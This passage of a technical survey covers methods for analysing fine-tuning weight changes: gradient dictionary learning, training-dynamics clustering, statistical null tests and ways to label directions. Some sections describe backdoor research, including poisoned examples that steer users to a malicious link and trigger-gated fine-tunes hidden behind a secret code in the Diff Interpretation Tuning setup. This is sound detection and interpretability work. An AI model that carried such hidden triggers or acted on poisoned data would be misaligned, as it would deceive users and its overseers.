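3. Find 500 shared directions, called atoms, such that a few of them together approximate each compressed gradient.
4. Score how well the gradients of each atom's strongest examples agree.
5. Convert the atom back into a change to the LoRA weights, so that it can be tested on the model.

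The compression is based on curvature. Some directions in weight space affect the loss much more than others, and without a correction they would dominate any comparison. For each of the 136 LoRA factor matrices, Rosser keeps only the gradient's components along the 50 directions with the highest estimated curvature, then divides each component by the square root of that curvature. For example, a component of 10 along a direction with curvature 100 and a component of 1 along a direction with curvature 1 both become 1.

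Step 3 is called sparse dictionary learning. After scaling every compressed gradient to length one, it approximates the gradient of example *i* as

ĝᵢ ≈ αᵢ₁d₁ + αᵢ₂d₂ + … + αᵢ₅₀₀d₅₀₀,

where the *d*'s are the atoms and the α's say how much of each atom the example uses. The algorithm adjusts both to reduce the error, with a penalty that pushes most of the α's to zero. A yes/no question about arithmetic could therefore use one atom for yes/no answers and another for arithmetic, whereas k-means would have to choose between them.

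The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. At 0.01, a typical atom involved about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples and blended unrelated tasks. At 0.1, the setting Rosser used, a typical atom involved about 100. At 1.0, every α was zero and the method found nothing.

An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients from its 20 strongest examples. Rosser computes it from the uncompressed gradients so that similarity introduced by compression cannot raise the score. Forty-three atoms scored above 0.1, and five of those scored above 0.5. These five correspond to the four types of task already mentioned and to sorting items into several categories.

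Rosser read the strongest examples of the 50 most coherent atoms and wrote a description of each. Several descriptions were much the same, with three about correcting grammar and five about writing code. These atoms might differ in real ways, such as programming language, but a dictionary with room for 500 atoms may also split one behaviour into several. Other atoms mixed behaviours, including one that combined code, translation and operations on sets. The number of distinct, interpretable behaviours is therefore probably well below 43.

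Two atoms involved the reply "Please provide the input", which the model had learned to give when an instruction lacked the text it referred to. Rosser calls this "systematic refusal", though it is unrelated to harmful requests. The method is meant to find behaviours like this, which an auditor choosing behaviours in advance might not have thought to look for.

### Adding atoms to the weights

Rosser tested five atoms by adding each to the fine-tuned weights at five strengths and subtracting it at five strengths. Rosser then used a simple text search to count how many of each model version's responses to 100 prompts showed the behaviour. About 60 of the prompts invited it. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across the ten versions for each atom.

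| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Only the increase for bulleted lists is large. Random variation alone could produce gains of one or five percentage points with 100 prompts, especially since the table shows the best of ten versions. Rosser concludes that suppressing a behaviour is easier than amplifying it and says that all five behaviours fell to near zero, but code fell only to 28%.

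A rate of zero can also mean that the change damaged the model more generally. At high strengths, the yes/no atom made the responses incoherent, which would lower the count for almost any behaviour. With the missing-input atom, the model stopped asking for the input and answered "Okay." Rosser did not compare the atoms with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the suppression is specific to the atoms.

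Rosser suggests that coherence predicted the effects poorly because some behaviours were already close to their limit. Another reason may be that coherence is calculated from the original gradients, in which high-curvature directions dominate, while the dictionary uses the corrected ones. An atom's examples could therefore share its direction even if that direction makes up only a small part of their original gradients.

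Rosser computes every gradient at the fine-tuned weights, after training has made most of its changes. The atoms therefore describe changes that examples would still make to the finished model, not pieces of the delta. If training has converged, the examples' gradients nearly cancel, because otherwise another step would lower the average loss. Reconstructing how the delta formed would require gradients from throughout training.

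### Planted examples as a test

Backdoors provide a clearer test of gradient clustering, because the experimenters know which examples they planted. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduces GraCeFul, which takes gradients from only the matrix that produces the next-token scores, converts them to the frequency domain, and groups the examples with hierarchical clustering.

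*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares GraCeFul with a method, also called GradSentry, that examines each example separately. The method measures how evenly a gradient's 16 largest singular values are spread, using the entropy that defines effective rank. Zhao, Xu and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because these examples teach both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. They planted four kinds of trigger in question-answering data for Llama-2-7B, poisoning a tenth of the examples.

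On the WebQA dataset, GraCeFul found 89% to 90% of the poisoned examples and, judging by its reported scores, flagged almost no clean ones. GradSentry found every poisoned example, but 42% to 46% of the examples it flagged were clean. Models trained on the data left after filtering with either method never produced the planted response, so the poisoned examples GraCeFul missed did no measurable harm on this dataset.

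Zhao and colleagues argue that clustering can fail when there are too few examples, or when the poisoned ones are very rare or outnumber the clean ones. Every poisoned response in their experiments ended by directing the user to the same malicious link. Identical endings would probably produce similar gradients in the output matrix whatever the trigger. The results therefore show that gradients can reveal a repeated output, but they are weaker evidence that gradients would group a backdoor's examples if their responses varied.

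### POLCA: following examples through training

With frequent checkpoints, an analyst can also group examples by when the model learned them. This works if the loss on examples that require the same skill drops at the same time. But one example may require several skills, and the model may learn different skills at the same time. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses these problems with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which divides each change in loss among directions in weight space.

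For example, suppose a training step moves two weights by (0.1, −0.2). One example has gradient (−4, 0) and another has gradient (0, 2). The loss on both falls by 0.4, so their loss curves look the same at this step. But the first example improved because of the first weight, and the second because of the second weight. For a direction *b* of length one, the change in loss on example *x* due to movement along *b* is approximately

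(b · ∇L(x)) × (b · (θ_new − θ_old)),

where ∇L(x) is the example's gradient and the last bracket is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. POLCA also adds a small correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives a curve for each example and direction, called the projected loss.

At regular intervals during training, the researchers choose the direction in which the loss has the sharpest curvature, apart from those already chosen. They drop any direction along which the average loss rose, since the model was probably oscillating along it rather than learning. They then cluster the curves for each direction separately with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without requiring the number of groups in advance and leaves outliers ungrouped.

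Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that they trained from scratch to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The test set contained 1,250 sums with four output digits each, or 5,000 digits in total. The model needs a different skill for each position in the answer, and sometimes it must carry a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position but not by whether they involved a carry. Even in the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one. That is about what chance would produce, because adding random numbers causes a carry into the tens or hundreds place a little under half the time.

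The projected losses worked much better. One cluster along the first direction contained mainly digits in the thousands place, and 90% of the digits in one cluster along the second direction involved carrying. The researchers compared several ways of dividing up the loss and counted how many clusters showed a sudden change after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already levelled off.

| Curves they clustered | Highest share of carrying in a cluster | Clusters with a late sudden change |
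|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss along high-curvature directions (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

The 97% comes from the best cluster across all 50 directions, which the researchers identified using the correct labels. They also chose the clustering settings to work well on this task. An analyst without labels would have many clusters and no way to know which ones corresponded to a skill. The best POLCA cluster also contained only 74% of the carrying digits, excluding outliers.

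Random directions work surprisingly well, which suggests that carrying examples can be grouped even if none of the chosen directions has a special connection to carrying. A good cluster along a direction is therefore not enough to show that the network stores the skill there. High-curvature directions had a much clearer advantage in revealing late changes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and followed its predictions for 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with a simple grammatical pattern. One cluster involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its projected loss moved in the opposite direction to that of a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The automatic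 labels used only parts of speech, so they would have missed skills that do not follow a grammatical pattern.

Neither experiment involved a fine-tune, but the method could in principle be applied to one. For each direction *b*, the movements between checkpoints add up to b · Δθ, the delta's component along that direction. POLCA can therefore show which examples benefited as that component grew. It can also detect learning along a direction even if the weights later moved back, which the delta would not show.

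### Costs and choices

Storing every gradient quickly becomes impractical. Rosser's 5,000 gradients, computed for a small LoRA update, contain 11 billion numbers, or about 44 gigabytes at four bytes each. For a full fine-tune of a model with four billion weights, the same number of gradients would take about 80 terabytes. After the initial curvature estimate, the analysis of the small LoRA update took about 25 minutes, including three minutes on eight GPUs to compute the gradients.

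In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) process gradients one at a time to avoid storing them. They apply SVD to the gradients of a small sample to estimate the number of groups and their starting centres. The algorithm then assigns each later gradient to a group and moves that group's centre slightly, after which it can discard the gradient. They argue that compressing gradients with random projections, the more common solution, loses useful information. They train a separate LoRA adapter on each group, so their evidence is mainly that the adapters score better on benchmarks, not that each group is a single skill.

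POLCA also requires estimating curvature and needs many checkpoints, which developers rarely publish. Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that fewer checkpoints may be feasible for larger models, which would make the curves less informative.

The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the examples. Rosser chose 500 atoms, and Michaud and colleagues tried many numbers of clusters because they had no principled way to choose one. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, used a stopping rule instead. They studied a small transformer that turns digits into English number names, and grouped its predictions by how much the updates at each stage of training improved them. They kept adding groups until the next one would explain less than 3% of the variation in a layer, a threshold that is itself a choice. This gave 13 groups, while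 a finer analysis gave 22. They note that future work on less structured tasks will need to check whether the groups remain stable across training runs.

The groups may not correspond to skills. Examples can have similar gradients just because their responses share a format or length. Subject matter seems to have less influence, as Sridharan and colleagues found little correlation between how similar two examples are in meaning and how similar their gradients are.

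Even a group that corresponds to a skill shows only what the data pushes the model towards. OLMo's maths examples, for instance, might have formed a tight group even though they left the model poor at school maths. Gemma-3 4B could presumably do simple arithmetic before Rosser fine-tuned it, so a coherent arithmetic atom is not evidence that the fine-tuning added arithmetic. Examples that a model already handles well tend to have small gradients, but Rosser's method removes this difference in size by scaling every gradient to length one. To find out what the fine-tuning added, the analyst would still have to compare the behaviour of the base and fine-tuned models.

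## Telling real groups from noise

Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data have none, so an analyst needs to run the same analysis on a null, which is data made to lack the structure in question. Some nulls take a few lines of arithmetic, while others require training new models.

### How noise comes to look grouped

K-means can score well with two clusters even when the data form only one group. Suppose an analyst summarises each fine-tune by one number, and the numbers follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. K-means with k = 2 cuts the curve at its mean. The average of each half is √(2/π), or about 0.80, from the cut. Squaring that distance gives the share of the variance that the split explains, which is 2/π, or about 64%. The silhouette score is about 0.55.

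The effect weakens as the number of dimensions grows. If the data vary equally in 100 dimensions, splitting them into two clusters explains only 0.6% of the variance. But analysts often reduce deltas to a few coordinates before clustering, which makes the effect strong again.

The meaning of a silhouette score therefore depends on how the groups were chosen. Pure noise can score 0.55 when an algorithm chose the groups to fit the data, but it scores near zero or slightly below when the analyst fixed the groups beforehand. The 0.61 that Xu and colleagues reported for activation differences is strong evidence because their groups were the known training domains.

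Two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE can mislead in a similar way. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that data with almost no separation can produce a map with perfectly separated clusters. t-SNE converts the distance d between two points into an affinity by dividing exp(−d²/2s²), where s sets the size of the neighbourhood, by the sum of the same expression over all the other points. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−C/2s²), which cancels, so the affinities and the map stay the same.

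For example, suppose points are 1 apart within a group and 2 apart across groups, so the squared distances are 1 and 4 and the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives distances of 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette score falls to about 0.015, but t-SNE still shows the same separate groups. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this on genetic data from 2,638 cells by building a second dataset with a nearly identical t-SNE map but much weaker clusters.

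Something similar can happen naturally with deltas. If each delta contains independent noise of about the same length, every squared distance between deltas rises by about the same amount. A t-SNE map can then reveal a real but faint grouping without showing that it is faint.

Deltas for different tasks are often nearly perpendicular, so after scaling to length one they are all about the same distance apart. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE is especially unstable on such data, since arbitrarily small changes to the distances can produce any map the method is capable of producing. They chose those changes deliberately, and random noise would rarely have such a dramatic effect. Their other results are more relevant to ordinary use:

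- t-SNE cannot place one point extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster, so an unknown fine-tune unlike anything in the library could look like a member of a group.
- Adding a single point at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the visible separation. A library could contain such a point if someone had uploaded an average of the other models.

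It is safer to use these maps to suggest groups, and to measure the separation with the original distances.

### How large a singular value noise can produce

When the question is whether a direction in a single delta is real, random matrix theory provides a null without any simulation. If every entry of an m by n matrix is independent noise with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is close to

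σ(√m + √n).

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of pure noise with σ = 0.0001, the largest singular value is about 0.0001 × (64 + 64) = 0.0128. The values below it decline smoothly, so the 20 strongest directions all have singular values close to 0.0128. An analyst who always keeps 20 directions per matrix would keep 20 even if none were real.

Suppose the matrix also contains a real rank-one change of strength θ. If θ is below σ(mn)^(1/4), which is 0.0064 here, the change produces no visible outlier among the singular values. Above that threshold, the largest singular value of a square matrix rises to about θ + 0.0064²/θ. The direction SVD returns is still only partly correct, with a cosine of about √(1 − (0.0064/θ)²) to the true direction.

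| Strength of the real change | Largest singular value | Cosine of the found direction with the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0064 or less | 0.0128 | About 0 |
| 0.0070 | 0.0129 | 0.41 |
| 0.0096 | 0.0139 | 0.75 |
| 0.0128 | 0.0160 | 0.87 |
| 0.0256 | 0.0272 | 0.97 |

A direction can thus be statistically real but too inaccurate to interpret. At a strength of 0.0070, most of the direction the analyst tries to name is noise.

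SVD is still good at finding changes that are too small to see in individual weights. A change of strength 0.0128 spread evenly over the matrix alters each weight by about 0.000003, which is 32 times smaller than the noise. This change makes up only 0.1% of the total squared change but produces a clear outlier among the singular values.

The analyst can estimate σ from the delta itself, because a few strong directions barely change the median singular value. In a square matrix of pure noise, the median is about 0.81σ√n, and the largest singular value should be about 2.5 times the median. A singular value well above that may reflect a real direction. Some noise comes from rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for storing weights, possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so any smaller change is either lost or rounded up to a full step.

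Trained networks contain a lot of apparent noise. *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* reports that most singular values of trained image networks follow the predictions for random matrices, with significant deviations in only part of the spectrum. That result applies to complete weights, which start out random. A delta subtracts the starting weights, so its noise has other causes and may not be as uniform.

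If some rows or columns changed much more than others, the formula puts the noise limit too low. A simple alternative is to randomly flip the sign of each entry of ΔW, recompute the largest singular value, and repeat 100 times. Flipping signs preserves the size of each entry's change but destroys any pattern across entries.

Neither method suits a LoRA update. A rank-8 update has only eight non-zero singular values, so its median singular value is zero and there is no background noise from which to estimate σ. Sign flips would turn the update into a full-rank matrix, which LoRA could not have produced.

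### Permuting the labels

When the analyst has labels for a collection of fine-tunes, a permutation test can check whether fine-tunes with the same label are more alike than chance would make them:

1. Choose a score, such as the average cosine between fine-tunes with the same label.
2. Compute it for the real labels.
3. Reassign the labels at random, keeping the group sizes, and compute the score again. Repeat this thousands of times, or for every possible arrangement if there are few.
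4. Find the share of arrangements, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The test makes no assumption about how the weights are distributed, but a small collection of models limits how strong the result can be. With g groups of s models each, there are (gs)! / ((s!)^g × g!) different arrangements.

| Collection | Arrangements | Smallest possible p-value |
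|---|---|---|
| 4 models in two pairs | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 models in two groups of three | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 models in two groups of four | 35 | 0.029 |
| 9 models in three groups of three | 280 | 0.0036 |
| 15 models in five groups of three | 1,401,400 | 0.0000007 |

Four models in two pairs are too few to provide convincing evidence of real groups, even if the cosine similarity is 0.99 within each pair and 0 between pairs. Some published comparisons use only a few more models.

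The last row of the table matches Xu and colleagues' design. Their flattened LoRA weights had an average silhouette score of −0.043, and a permutation test could show whether the domains had any effect on those weights. If most random assignments of the domain labels scored around −0.08, for instance, −0.043 would be evidence that adapters from the same domain were slightly closer together than expected by chance. The test needs only the original 15 adapters, with no further training.

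A permutation test is valid only if the labels don't come from the deltas being tested. In the bell curve example, the two halves that k-means found have a silhouette score of 0.55, while random labels would score about zero, so the test would give a tiny p-value for groups that don't exist. To test groups that an algorithm found, the analyst needs a null for the whole procedure. One option is to generate datasets from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same mean and the same spread in each direction as the real data, cluster each one, and count how often the score is at least as high as the real data's.

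Random reassignment must also match how the collection was built. The collection of face adapters includes many repeats of the same faces, and treating them as independent would make almost any grouping look significant. For a label such as age or hair colour, the analyst should permute the labels among faces, not adapters. Similarly, if each of five domains has one adapter from each of three seeds, the analyst should shuffle domain labels only among adapters with the same seed. This leaves 14,400 arrangements, which is plenty, and prevents similarity due to a shared seed from affecting the p-value.

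An analyst who tests 40 directions in each of 32 layers runs 1,280 tests and should expect about 64 p-values below 0.05 even if there are no real groups. One remedy is to record the best score across all layers and directions for each random arrangement, then compare the best real score with those scores. The same correction applies when an analyst tries several values of k and reports the clearest result.

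### Repeating the clustering

A clustering can have a low p-value even if the boundaries between its groups are in the wrong places. K-means can give different groups from different starting centres, so the analyst should run it many times and compare the results with the adjusted Rand index. The analyst can also drop a random fifth of the collection, cluster the rest, and repeat this 100 times to see how much the groups depend on particular models. Two models have a stable relationship if they share a group in nearly all or nearly none of the runs that include both. If they share one in about half of those runs, the boundary between them is probably arbitrary.

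Varying k also helps, because well-separated groups tend to stay whole or split internally when k increases by one, whereas arbitrary boundaries move throughout the collection. But an arbitrary boundary can also be very stable. If the data form one long, narrow cloud, k-means with k = 2 will cut it across the middle nearly every time, so the analyst should also measure stability on the single-cloud null.

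Retraining with new seeds is a stronger test, because it shows whether the groups reappear in newly trained models. Jang, Yun and Han (2024) measured the effect of the seed alone in *Model Stock*. They fine-tuned CLIP 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed, which set the order of the images and the random alterations to them. All 50 models were almost exactly the same distance from their average, with a mean of 13.133 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Within each layer, the deltas also had nearly the same length, and the angle between any two was nearly the same.

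Their results closely match what independent noise would produce. If each model is a common average plus independent noise, the average of N of the 50 models should be √((1/N − 1/50)/(1 − 1/50)) times as far from the average of all 50 as a single model is.

| Models averaged | Distance predicted for independent noise | Distance measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.19 | 9.19 |
| 3 | 7.43 | 7.44 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 5.63 |

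These 50 models therefore have no subgroups worth looking for, although k-means would divide them into as many groups as the analyst requested. Averaging all 50 models raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.6%, so the seed-specific part of each delta does not seem to contain extra skill.

Retraining library members also sets a realistic standard for similarity, because an unknown model will rarely be closer to a member than a retrained copy of that member would be.

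### The choice of null

Shuffling the entries of a delta produces a null that is too easy to beat, because training tends to concentrate the change in a few directions whatever the task. Each token contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient of a weight matrix, and these contributions overlap because the inputs to a layer tend to have a lot in common. Shuffling scatters this pattern across the whole matrix. For example, suppose a rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has half its entries equal to 1/4,096 and half equal to −1/4,096. Its largest singular value is 1. After shuffling, the largest singular value is about 128/4,096, or 0.03. The real delta's largest singular value is about 32 times the null's, and this would be true whatever the model had learned.

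| Null | What it preserves | What a result that beats it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the entries of ΔW | The values, but not their positions | ΔW has some pattern, as nearly every trained delta does |
| Rotate the directions of ΔW at random | The size and singular values | The directions match the comparison better than random ones |
| Permute the labels | Every delta | Similarity follows the labels, or some training setting that varies with them |
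| Fine-tune on neutral data with the same recipe | The base model, training settings and format | The result depends on the content of the training data |

The last null is the most useful for identifying what fine-tuning added. Liao and colleagues' fine-tune with generic captions is an example. A matched random control serves a similar purpose when an analyst edits the weights to test their effect.

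To make neutral data for studying a medical fine-tune, an analyst could use general questions with the same prompt template and similar answer lengths, and train for the same number of steps. Training on the base model's own answers would match the format better, but the model would have little to learn, so the delta might be much smaller. Several neutral fine-tunes with different seeds are better than one because they show how much the result varies by chance.

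In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested whether a LoRA update changes a model's activations in the same direction for every input. For 18 language models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, they subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for each input, then computed the cosine between that change and the average change over all inputs. The mean cosine was 0.91, but the null, a LoRA update filled with random weights, scored 0.84. The high cosine is therefore weak evidence on its own that training found one shared direction per task.

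A random update probably scores so high because the inputs for one task already produce similar activations, and multiplying similar vectors by the same matrix usually gives similar results. To test whether the shared direction was specific to the task, Gröger and colleagues separately trained a "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector per layer to the activations for every input. They compared this vector with the average change from LoRA. They did the same for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or format.

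| What they compared | Tasks, trained LoRA | Tasks, random LoRA | Behaviours, trained LoRA | Behaviours, random LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input's change with the average change | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| The average change with the separately trained vector | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The lower row is much better evidence of learning, although its cosines are smaller. Only a comparison with the random update makes this clear.

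### When a tiny cosine is significant

In a large model, even a very small similarity can pass a statistical test. If two deltas each have ten million independent random entries, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000,000, or about 0.0003. A cosine of 0.01 is then more than 30 standard deviations from zero, so the test would correctly reject chance. But the two deltas might have only 1% of their squared size in common, and that 1% could come from learning the same prompt format rather than a shared skill.

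The figure of 0.0003 can be far too small, because the entries of real deltas are not independent. For example, if two rank-one updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have random input and output directions, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/4,096, or 0.00024. If they share an input direction and only the output directions are random, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.01 would be unremarkable. Comparing a cosine with the cosines between neutral fine-tunes avoids having to work out how many entries are effectively independent.

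### Training settings that can pass for skills

A grouping can be stronger than a random null would produce and stay stable under resampling, but still reflect something other than what the models learned. Several of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier show how this can happen.

| Setting | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fine-tunes of two versions of RoBERTa grouped by version | Cluster fine-tunes of each base separately |
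| Learning rate | Xu and colleagues' activation groups became less distinct when it varied | Use several learning rates for every task |
| Amount of data or length of run | Liu and colleagues' adapters trained on three paintings moved away from those trained on 15 | Match the runs, or check whether the groups differ in length |
| Format | The same two attention heads changed for all four of Oikarinen and colleagues' tasks, perhaps because every prompt contained solved examples | Include unrelated tasks in the same format |

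An analyst with good records can compute the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and each training setting, and between the clusters and the tasks. This comparison can't separate the effects of a setting and a task that always occur together. If every maths model used a high learning rate and every law model a low one, no analysis of that collection can show whether the task or the learning rate caused the clusters. A reference library should therefore be trained using every setting with every task.

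Similarities caused by a shared random seed have already misled researchers. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) examined LoRA updates to RoBERTa that clients had each trained on their own share of a dataset. The clients' A matrices were similar, even though training had moved them away from their starting values. According to Ban and Ji, researchers attributed this similarity to shared knowledge, and some methods began to use a single A matrix for several tasks or clients. Ban and Ji's comparison of seeds suggested that the similarity came from the shared starting values instead.

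Ban and Ji also trained eight clients, each on a different language task, while a central server averaged either their A matrices or their B matrices. They scored every client on all eight tasks by how many words its answers had in common with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Clients averaged 66.3 when they shared B and 44.3 when they shared A, so the A matrices were less useful for transferring knowledge even though they looked more alike.

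### Directions common to most fine-tunes

If nearly all fine-tunes change the same few directions, finding those directions in an unknown model reveals little about its training. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that fine-tunes commonly share directions in this way. They took 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task, stacked the matching matrices and applied SVD. In every layer, most of the variation lay along 16 or fewer directions.

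To test whether these directions mattered, they rebuilt nine adapters using only directions found in the others. They scored the models' answers by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The original adapters scored 73.7. The rebuilt ones scored 55.8 when the directions came from 50 adapters, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. In another test, adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions performed far worse. The shared directions therefore account for most of these adapters' performance, at least on tasks similar to those in the library.

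Kaushik and colleagues' null for the singular values was a set of models that had each learned separate directions. Anything the adapters had in common would produce a departure from this null, including the training recipe, prompt format or seed. The adapters have rank 16, so if all 500 started from the same A matrix and it barely changed, stacking the A matrices would give about 16 dominant directions even if the tasks had nothing in common. A shared seed could not explain similar B matrices, which start at zero. The effect of a shared seed would also be apparent from a handful of adapters, so the steady improvement between 50 and 250 suggests that some of the shared structure was learned. They leave experiments that isolate individual factors to future work.

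The paper also reports similar patterns in full weights, including those of 50 fine-tunes of LLaMA-3-8B. This is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning adds, because the method doesn't subtract the base model's matrix before applying SVD. It subtracts only an average for each row or column position, so fine-tunes of the same base would share directions even if their deltas were unrelated. Repeating the analysis on the deltas would remove this problem.

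Adapters that share a set of directions may still form groups by task, because each one combines the directions differently. But the shared directions also make chance similarities larger. If two updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are random except that they write to the same 16 output directions, their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 0.004, which is 16 times the value for unrestricted updates. Before naming a direction in an unknown delta, an analyst should check how much of it lies within the directions common to a library of unrelated fine-tunes. Kaushik and colleagues do not identify what the shared directions do, and they list this as a limitation.

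### Clusters that did not depend on the training data

The clearest warning comes from *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (September 2025), which clustered the weight matrices within a model. Each of the 16 layers in LLaMA-3.2-1B has seven such matrices: query, key, value and output for attention, and gate, up and down for the MLP block. The researchers took the 16 largest singular values of each of the 112 matrices, normalised them, and applied k-means with k = 2. All the query and key matrices fell into one group, and all the value matrices and most of the output, up and down matrices fell into the other. The researchers then averaged the 0 or 1 labels over the layers for each type of matrix and called the resulting seven numbers the clustering vector.

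They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B with LoRA on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of reasoning problems. They multiplied B by A to get each update, then calculated the update's clustering vector in the same way. For both models and both datasets, this vector was identical to the one for the original model's weights.

The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had preserved the relationships between weights. The clusters never changed, so they would have passed a stability test perfectly.

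Clustering with k = 2 always produces two groups, and the study included no null to compare them with, so it is unclear whether the groups reflect anything that even the original models learned. They might depend only on the architecture, since matrices of different types can have different shapes and receive different inputs. Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of each model, and on LoRA updates with random B and A matrices, would test this. The clustering vector is also a coarse measure, because the singular values can change considerably without moving any matrix to the other group.

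The study's other profile, which did vary with the dataset, is based on the standard deviation of the weights in each type of matrix. It looks more promising for identifying training data, but two datasets are too few to establish what it measures. Each training run made one pass through its dataset, so if the datasets differed in size, the runs also differed in length. Fine-tuning on equal-sized samples from many datasets would show whether the profile reflects their content rather than run length.

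### Checklist

1. Confirm that all the deltas come from the same base model, and count near-duplicates once.
2. Choose the similarity measure, the score and the range of k before looking at the labels.
3. For a direction in a full fine-tune, compare its singular value with the noise limit or with random sign flips.
4. For known labels, run a permutation test within seeds and other training settings. For groups that an algorithm found, rerun the whole procedure on data from a single cloud.
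5. Repeat the clustering with different starting centres, subsets of models and values of k, and with retrained models if possible.
6. Train several neutral fine-tunes with the same recipe, and discount any direction or component that also changes in them.
7. Check whether the groups match the seed, learning rate, run length or format better than they match the skill.
8. Report the number of models, the null and every setting tried, along with the score.

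## Putting a name to a group

A group of weight changes can pass every test for noise and still have no label. If the group is a cluster of whole fine-tunes, the analyst can label it based on its known members. For a direction or component within a single delta, the analyst usually has to find a name by examining the texts that activate it, examining the words it promotes, or training the model to describe how it changed. All three methods can also produce a convincing name when none is justified.

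### The texts that activate a direction

Zhong and Raghunathan labelled directions in released chat models by finding the texts in a large collection that aligned most with each direction and summarising what those texts had in common. The method requires no training, but the collection has to include texts that bring out the behaviour. If an analyst reads only the top ten texts, a direction that responds to all poetry could get the label "haiku" because those ten are haiku. Also reading some texts that align moderately with the direction makes this mistake easier to spot.

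Kassem and colleagues applied the method to directions from their shared dictionary. One of their models had been trained only on number sequences and had learned from them to prefer cats. For one of its directions, the most common words in the top texts included "cats", "game", "levels", "points" and "score". Someone who didn't know about the model's preference could not tell from this list whether the direction concerned cats or computer games. Kassem and colleagues therefore also added each direction to the model's activations as it wrote, then subtracted it, and checked how the responses changed.

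This check matters because the texts show when a direction is active but not what it does. A direction that is active on maths questions might make the model number its steps or refuse to answer.

### The words a direction promotes

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector with a stored vector for that token. Vocabulary projection puts an output direction *v* in place of the final activation:

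z = W_U(γ ⊙ v),

where W_U has one row per token, γ contains the scaling factors of the last normalisation layer, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The tokens with the highest scores in z are the ones the direction promotes most. For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the scaling factors are all 1, and the stored vectors are (1, 2) for "cake" and (−2, 0.5) for "court". The scores are 2.2 for "cake" and −0.8 for "court". Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, SVD could equally have returned (−0.6, −0.8), which puts "court" on top. The analyst should therefore read both ends of the list.

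Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tested vocabulary projection on LoRA updates that each encoded a "skill", meaning a document of instructions for a type of task. Updates for different skills were very similar (average cosine 0.88). Without centring, 40% of an update's top 40 words appeared in its own document, compared with 8% in other skills' documents. Centring raised these figures to 73% and 11%.

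These updates were an easy case, because a separate network had converted each document directly into weights. The method also covers only matrices that write to the shared token vector, which were 72 of the 252 matrices in each update. It is less reliable in early layers, because later layers transform the vector before the model uses it to choose a token. A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. For example, "refund", "manager" and "approve" could come from a rule to approve refunds without a manager or a rule never to do so.

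### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues published Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They train a LoRA adapter that, once attached to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe what its fine-tuning changed. To get training examples with known answers, they made thousands of small fine-tunes themselves:

1. Choose a topic, and have a language model answer 270 questions as a fan of that topic.
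2. Fine-tune the base model with a rank-1 LoRA update to give such answers only when the user's message begins with a secret numeric code. Penalise any departure from the base model's responses when the code is wrong or missing.
3. Repeat this for 4,660 topics.
4. Train a single rank-16 adapter so that any of these fine-tunes, with the adapter attached, answers "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
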